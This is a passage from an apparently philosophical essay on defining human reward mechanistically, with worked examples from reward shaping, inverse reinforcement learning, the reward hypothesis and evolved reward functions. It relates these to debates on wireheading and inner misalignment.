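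This only partly meets the challenge. De Font-Reaulx had also described temporal-difference learning as a special case of the evidential reading, in which the signal is perfectly accurate, so the same program fits both readings. A program is easier to classify if it stores beliefs about θ and can attribute a high signal to something other than θ. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter have described an idealised agent of roughly this kind, designed mainly to avoid wireheading. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* cites it as an earlier version of its own model. The distinction can therefore affect what a machine does, but neither de Font-Reaulx nor Wentworth and Lorell have found the corresponding beliefs in a brain.

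### Values in the choice of options

All these models take the list of states and actions for granted. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a person's values lie partly in how she draws up that list. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha says she no longer cares about the rule against mixing meat and dairy, and her feelings match what she says. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" instead of, say, "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and still holds some of her old values.

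One might object that Masha's categories are only left over from her old values. Aronowitz accepts a similar account of some machines. An engineer building a robot for hedge mazes can first decide what to reward and then work out which map would help the robot most. A robot that trims the hedges needs to know their height, while one that only walks through the maze needs a floor plan. We could guess each robot's job from its map, but only because the engineer chose the map to suit the job.

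People's categories have other sources, including language. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, a change that French tends to describe with a new verb. Aronowitz argues that our categories are part of what we value, because they don't simply follow from our rewards and they influence what we do in ways that make sense.

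Her case of Hamza shows how much this can matter. He wants to protect birds, and he is buying windows. He knows that a visible coating prevents collisions, but he doesn't think of it while he is shopping and divides the windows into single-pane and double-pane. Suppose the windows kill these numbers of birds a year, and the shop stocks equal numbers of each kind:

| | Coated | Uncoated | Average |
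|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pane | 3 | 17 | 10 |
| Double-pane | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Average | 2 | 17 | |

Hamza chooses double-pane windows and can expect to kill 9 birds a year. If he had asked for coated windows, he could have expected to kill 2. Even a perfectly accurate reward signal for every bird wouldn't help him, because his estimates would settle at the averages for the two categories he uses.

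Hamza's mistake could also be a failure of attention in someone who cares about birds as much as he says. Aronowitz's view makes more difference in the opposite case, Zaid's. He doesn't care about birds but picks up from his brother the habit of noticing what affects them. She thinks Zaid now has a reason to start caring, because his values would then fit together better, although she isn't sure everyone will find this intuitive. Dropping the habit would also improve the fit, so the argument doesn't settle which he should do. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* takes up her idea in a formal model where goals shape how people divide up their experience and those divisions shape their goals.

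## What a mechanistic definition of human reward must specify

Even if reward is only evidence of what a person values, anyone studying it has to know which brain events count as reward. In the 2022 thread, Collman said it would help to have "some crisp and clear mechanistic notion of what counted as human reward", but he doubted that there was one. His own suggestion, that people do whatever is most rewarding in the moment, was circular, because he could measure this reward only by looking at what they did. If a woman works all evening, we conclude that working was more rewarding than going out, and if she goes out, we conclude the opposite. We learn nothing about her from the theory, because it fits anything she might do.

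RL theory has a formal version of the same trick. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any fixed policy becomes optimal if we define the reward as +1 for doing what the policy does and −1 for doing anything else. By this method, a moth that flies into a flame is maximising its reward, and so are people, whether they refuse electrodes or beg for them.

To get out of the circle, we need a way to find out what someone's reward was without first looking at what she chose. A definition that allows this has to fix at least six things:

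1. Where the signal is, meaning which cells or connections carry it.
2. What it teaches. A signal that makes a mouse repeat whatever it has been doing is different from one that makes it seek food.
3. Its form and scale: whether it is one number or several, what counts as zero, and what counts as twice as much.
4. Its timing, including whether it comes when a person eats a salty cracker or already when she thinks of eating it.
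5. How it differs from learned value. The philosopher Julia Haas gives the example of coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself, but grinding the beans almost certainly isn't. It has value because it leads to the drink.
6. Which intervention would show that it is the reward. If we change a signal, keep everything else the same, and find that the person's later wants are no different, we probably have the wrong signal.

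### The reward that best explains a person's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a person's behavior, a reward function that would explain it. We could define a person's reward as whatever function this method finds. This definition can have testable consequences, because we could infer the function from her choices from Monday to Friday, use it to predict what she does on Saturday, and turn out to be wrong.

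The trouble is that many different functions make the same predictions. Suppose a woman grinds coffee and then drinks it, and we explain this with a reward of 0 for grinding and 10 for drinking. Now give every state a number Φ (phi), known as its potential, and change each reward like this:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1 and the potential is 0 before she grinds the beans, 4 when the coffee is ground, and 0 after she has drunk it, the reward for grinding becomes 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 and the reward for drinking becomes 10 + 0 − 4 = 6. The total is 10 in both versions. She loses whatever potential she gained by entering a state when she leaves it, so all the plans open to her at the start change by the same amount, and the best one is still the best. Her behavior is therefore equally consistent with her liking to grind coffee and with her not caring about it.

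Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding a potential in this way never changes the best policy, and that no other change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, preserves the best policy in every environment. For example, if we added 4 to the reward for grinding and took nothing away afterwards, the best policy might be to grind some beans, throw them out and grind some more.

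According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studying people's mistakes doesn't remove the ambiguity about their reward function under one common model. The model assumes that a person usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, and does so less often the worse it is. Two reward functions still lead to exactly the same behaviour if they differ only by a potential. They can also differ in how they spread reward over the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same. If a gambler always has an even chance of winning and nothing else depends on the result, we can't tell whether he gets 10 for winning and 0 for losing, or 5 for both.

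*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that a similar ambiguity affects people whose preferences shift as a reward gets closer but who foresee this and plan around it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the basic result to a much wider class of environments. In a fixed environment, we can identify the reward only up to a potential, and we learn nothing about the reward for events with zero probability under the best policy.

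This gap in what we can find out matters for wireheading. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the rewards for impossible events can take any value without changing the return of any possible course of events. Somebody who will never come near an electrode would make the same choices whether the reward for using one was 0 or 1,000. We could learn more by offering her one. Watching people in several environments also reduces the ambiguity, as the paper explains, but adding a potential to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged in all of them.

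Recording the brain's prediction errors might not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that gets rewards with a potential added to one that gets the original rewards but starts with the potential as its estimate of value. He proved that both make the same updates throughout learning, and that for a broad range of policies they behave indistinguishably.

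Suppose Ann gets a reward of 4 for grinding coffee and 6 for drinking it, and initially expects no reward. Ben gets 0 for grinding and 10 for drinking, but initially expects ground coffee to be worth 4. Both have a learning rate of 0.5 and don't discount future rewards.

| Prediction error | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First morning, after grinding | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 |
| First morning, after drinking | 6 + 0 − 0 = 6 | 10 + 0 − 4 = 6 |
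| Second morning, after grinding | 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 | 0 + 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Second morning, after drinking | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 | 10 + 0 − 7 = 3 |

Ann's and Ben's prediction errors will be the same every morning from then on. If dopamine neurons signal these errors, a neuroscientist recording from those neurons could not tell which person finds grinding rewarding and which only began with a good opinion of it. Taking away the drink wouldn't help tell them apart either, because Ben's opinion of ground coffee would fade, while Ann would lose her 4 points again every time she left the ground coffee behind.

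Few real brains are likely to have rewards that cancel out this exactly. If Ann liked grinding and lost nothing afterwards, she would carry on without the drink and Ben would stop. But we can't assume that from the outside. We would have to find the reward at a point before the brain combines it with the prediction, and the definition based on choices doesn't specify where to look.

### When goals fit into one number

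A person's goals also may not match any reward function. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that they do, because everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five conditions that a person's preferences must meet for this to be true. The preferences concern histories, which are sequences of everything she observes and does, and gambles between histories.

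| Condition | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | A judge who can't compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | Her preferences don't go round in a circle | A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one doesn't reverse her preference | A driver who keeps his average danger below a limit |
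| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | A parent who won't accept any risk to a child for money |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor | A diner who wants variety |

Suppose a driver wants to save as much time as he can while keeping his average danger at 2 or less. Road A saves 10 minutes with a danger of 2, and road B saves 20 minutes with a danger of 4, so he prefers A. Now suppose he must toss a coin and, if it lands tails, take a slow road that saves no time and has no danger. If he takes A on heads, he saves 5 minutes on average, with an average danger of 1. If he takes B on heads, he saves 10 minutes on average, with an average danger of 2, which is within his limit, so he now prefers B. No reward function can represent both preferences.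 Bowling and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that maximises one total while keeping another within bounds.

The diner likes fish and meat equally, but if she has fish today, she would rather have meat tomorrow. The difference between fish and meat is 0 when she considers them on their own, and multiplying 0 by any factor can't produce a preference. Her case is easier to fix because we can describe each meal together with the one before it. "Fish after fish" is then a different event from "fish after meat", and each can have its own reward.

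If a person meets all five conditions, there is a reward function r and a discount factor γ that rank every history as she does:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a single event, h is everything after it, and u is how good the whole history is. The discount factor can depend on the event. The reward function is unique except for its unit of measurement.

This is compatible with the coffee example, in which 0 and 10 did as well as 4 and 6, because Bowling and colleagues assume that we know how a person ranks all histories, including those that stop halfway. If everything ended as soon as the beans were ground, she would have 0 on one version and 4 on the other. Her choice between that history and one worth 2 on both versions would depend on which version was true, but she doesn't face such choices on ordinary mornings.

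Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices break the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that someone might have perfectly consistent goals and pursue them badly. If so, we can't infer people's goals from what they do without a theory of their mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that reward functions can represent human preferences, or that preferences adequately represent human values. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt completeness in particular. They ask how we could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. They don't want to give up reward functions, but they think researchers should know what writing one down excludes.

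The hypothesis is only about reward as a score, so none of this decides whether the brain has a reward signal. If a person met all five conditions, a reward function would describe her preferences, but nothing in her brain need correspond to it. Conversely, innate signals could train someone whose preferences were circular.

### The output of innate circuits

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning. He specifies "innate" because learned values also affect later learning. On his account, a normal human reward function gives positive values to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative values to injury and illness. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships are not rewards, because people have to learn to value them.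 Byrnes gives a similar list in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*: pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and there are various social drives.

This is probably what Turner had in mind, and it is better than the definition based on choices. It separates reward from learned value, and it suggests a place to look (the hypothalamus and brainstem) and an experiment. While a hungry animal eats a new food, we could silence the cells that respond to food, then see whether the animal seeks the new food later. If it eats normally but never seeks that food again, the cells were supplying a reward or something close to it.

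The definition must specify which "output" it means, because innate circuits also make people blink, sweat and swallow. The relevant output is the one that trains the learning system, and we don't yet know whether this is one signal or several. The word "stimuli" may also be too narrow. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that the drives behind human sociability, morality and self-image respond to what a person is thinking, as well as to what she does or what happens to her. Somebody who feels proud in bed, hours after being applauded, may be getting a reward without a stimulus.

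As with the salty cracker, such a reward depends partly on what the person has learned. A definition can allow for that by calling the reward function innate, but not the signal. But then we can't infer the function just by measuring the signal in one adult. We would also have to change what she believes while leaving her surroundings the same, for example by telling her that the applause was for somebody else.

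### Whatever triggers a particular kind of learning

Timothy Schroeder also defines reward by the learning it causes, but he uses this definition to explain desire. In 2014, he and Nomy Arpaly wrote that something is a reward if it "triggers a specific sort of learning", namely reinforcement learning. On their view, a person wants something for its own sake when their brain treats it as a reward.

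Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner moves towards him, he steps back in time, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he will be more likely to step back at the right moment again, and her smile was a reward. So he wanted her to smile, perhaps because a smile means approval and he wants approval for its own sake. He has this desire even when he is asleep. Schroeder compares the desire to a light bulb, seeing the smile to the switch that turns it on, and the learning signal to the light.

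The theory has an advantage over definitions based on behaviour. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. The reward function that best explains his behaviour would reward him for turning on radios. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that he doesn't want the radios on, if his brain doesn't produce the learning signal when he turns them on.

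Schroeder looks for the reward system in the ventral tegmental area, the substantia nigra and the basal ganglia, so his definition specifies a location. It can also be tested by blocking the learning signal and seeing whether the learning stops. But a review of *Three Faces of Desire*, the book where he first set out the theory, objects that he moves between two senses of "reward". In everyday speech, a reward is something a person has earned or worked for, and it changes what she does later because she expects another. In the other sense, a reward is a learning signal, which needn't be earned or work through expectation. If the two senses are different, finding out how reinforcement works won't tell us what it is to want something.

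A second objection concerns which part of the system to identify with desire. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She eats one to avoid upsetting her host, and loves it. Her brain immediately treated the taste as a reward, so Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along. They could reply that she had always wanted tasty food and didn't know that frog legs were tasty. Pober prefers to identify desires with the reward that the brain expects, so Marge starts to want frog legs only after the dinner.

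The choice affects how we judge addicts. An addict's brain keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder count this as a faulty prediction rather than a desire, so they conclude that the addict isn't acting on what he really wants and is less responsible for what he does. If Pober is right that the faulty prediction is the desire, that argument fails.

It also affects Turner's claim. If wanting something for its own sake is the same as treating it as a reward, nobody's basic desires can be misaligned with their rewards. They can be on Pober's theory, because people can expect too much or too little. But Marge was misaligned in this sense before the dinner, and it would be strange to call her dislike of frog legs an alignment failure.

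The theory's main weakness as a definition of reward is that it doesn't clearly separate reward from learned value. In Pober's description, the brain calculates how much reward has just arrived partly from stored values for things it has encountered before, and it revises those values as it learns. This suits Schroeder's purposes because people acquire new desires, but Turner wanted a fixed, unlearned circuit to compare people's desires with.

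### The reward that best serves fitness

Evolution offers a way to say what the unlearned part ought to be. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function for a learner by what happens when the learner uses it:

r\* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The learner receives reward according to r as it adapts to an environment. F measures the fitness of its life history, h, and E is the average over all the environments it might face. The learner tries to get reward and does not observe F. Evolution, or a programmer in its place, keeps the reward function that produces the highest average fitness.

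They tested the idea with a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, which walls divide into four rooms. Food is always in one corner and water in another, but the corners change from one environment to the next. Each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness, and eating prevents hunger for just one step. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty animal can't eat, and after a drink there is a one in ten chance at every step that thirst returns. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one over a lifetime of 75,000 steps was this:

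| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal gets 0.04 more reward when it isn't thirsty, so it finds water rewarding even though water adds nothing to its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. When the penalty was much larger, the animal drank so often that it didn't eat enough.

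The animal is both full and thirsty only when thirst returns in the single step after a meal. The reward of 1.0 for that state therefore hardly affects how the animal lives, even though it looks absurd because it seems to favor avoiding water. Selection has little influence on the reward for rare events, and it has had none on the reward for stimulation by an electrode.

In another experiment, the animal has to open a closed box and eat the food inside before it escapes. In one version, no food appears during the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps, so it gains no fitness in that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than the usual hungry state. The animal therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which an observer might have called curiosity or play, and it could eat as soon as the food arrived. An animal rewarded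 only for fitness had to learn at that point that boxes were worth opening.

The best reward also depends on how the learner works. In the food and water experiment, nearly every step brings a small negative reward. Singh and colleagues suggest that this encourages exploration. The animal starts with expectations close to zero, so whatever it tries is slightly disappointing, and it tries something else. Taking 0.05 off every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it is the same as adding a potential of 5 to every state (with their discount factor of 0.99, 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05). By Wiewiora's result, an animal that started out expecting 5 from every action would behave the same way without the subtraction. So evolution could have produced the same exploration through the rewards or through the starting expectations.

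This account separates reward from learned value. The reward function captures what is the same in every environment, such as the fact that water helps, and the value function captures where the water is in the current one. The account also gives Collman a worked example of a reward that evolved to work rather than to match fitness. But it doesn't specify a real person's reward. To calculate the best reward function for humans, we would need to know how our ancestors learned, where they lived and what counted as fitness there. Even then, evolution often produces a worse reward function than the best one, so we would have to go back to the innate circuits to find out which one humans have.

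### Whether Turner needs a definition

Turner thought his argument held even if nobody could say precisely what counts as human reward. He told Collman that there is an outer criterion "by which behavior is graded / feedback is given", and that a learner trained by it might end up pursuing something else.

Turner is right that we can know something has an effect without knowing how it works. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Turner also asked Collman to imagine having grown up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. Collman would then presumably be fond of spiders. We can believe this without knowing which cells are involved, whether the rewards form a single number, or how large they are. The same goes for the more general claim that innate feedback trains people to want things other than the feedback.

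However, the slash in Turner's phrase joins two of reward's roles, scoring behaviour and training the learner. Butlin thinks we can use reward's role in training to understand human reward functions. Turner needs only the effects of training to show that feedback exists, but he needs to know what is being graded and how the scores are combined to say that people fall short of a grade. He later denied in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward expresses how good an outcome is, so he could hardly have used it as a grade by then.

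The four definitions give different answers about someone who refuses a safe electrode:

| Definition of reward | Does she give up reward by refusing? |
|---|---|
| What best explains her choices | No, because her refusal is one of the choices to explain |
| The output of innate circuits | Probably, if the current drives those circuits, but not if it acts further along |
| What triggers reinforcement learning | She gives up a learning signal, but not necessarily anything she wants |
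| What best serves fitness | Nobody can say, because electrodes never affected our ancestors' fitness |

So Turner needs a precise definition of reward to say that people who refuse to wirehead are misaligned with their rewards, or that hedonists are more closely aligned with them than anyone else, though not to say that people are products of their rewards. Collman's two conditions for inner misalignment also need one, because we can't check whether people learn to maximise a quantity until somebody specifies it.

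### Human reward as a target for AI

Butlin needed to know what human reward is because some researchers propose building AI systems that learn what people value and then promote it. People value things in several ways, for example by choosing them, wanting them and taking pleasure in them, so an engineer has to decide which of these the system should learn. Butlin asked whether the reward function would be a good choice, which he judged by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

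He used a list of things that philosophers have thought make a life good, including pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. A high-reward life would do fairly well on this list. It would include plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if people get high social rewards only from real friends and family, close relationships. Knowledge and achievement are the most likely to be missing. But psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers suggest this is because progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include knowledge and the development of one's abilities.

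One of Butlin's three reasons for pessimism is that Barto's argument raises the possibility of producing a high-reward life through brain stimulation. A definition would remove this uncertainty because it would have to specify whether reward belongs to events such as meals and friendships or to the signals they cause. If it belongs to the events, an AI system couldn't raise a person's reward with an electrode. But an engineer who chose that definition for its convenience would be deciding what the AI should promote, rather than discovering something about the brain.

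Another is the uncertain connection between pleasure and reward. If pleasure is the reward, a pleasant life in a machine like Nozick's scores very highly. If pleasure is only one kind of reward, or only a signal that a reward has arrived, that life might not. No definition of reward can settle which is true, but with a good one we could measure the reward and see whether people's reports of pleasure rise and fall with it.

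Finally, people may not have reward functions. Butlin notes that most researchers think the brain has several systems for learning values, and that if these use different reward functions, nobody has a single one. RL may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose. A definition would tell neuroscientists what to look for, but they might find one reward function, several or none. If they found several, an engineer would still have to decide how to weight them, unless the brain already combined them.
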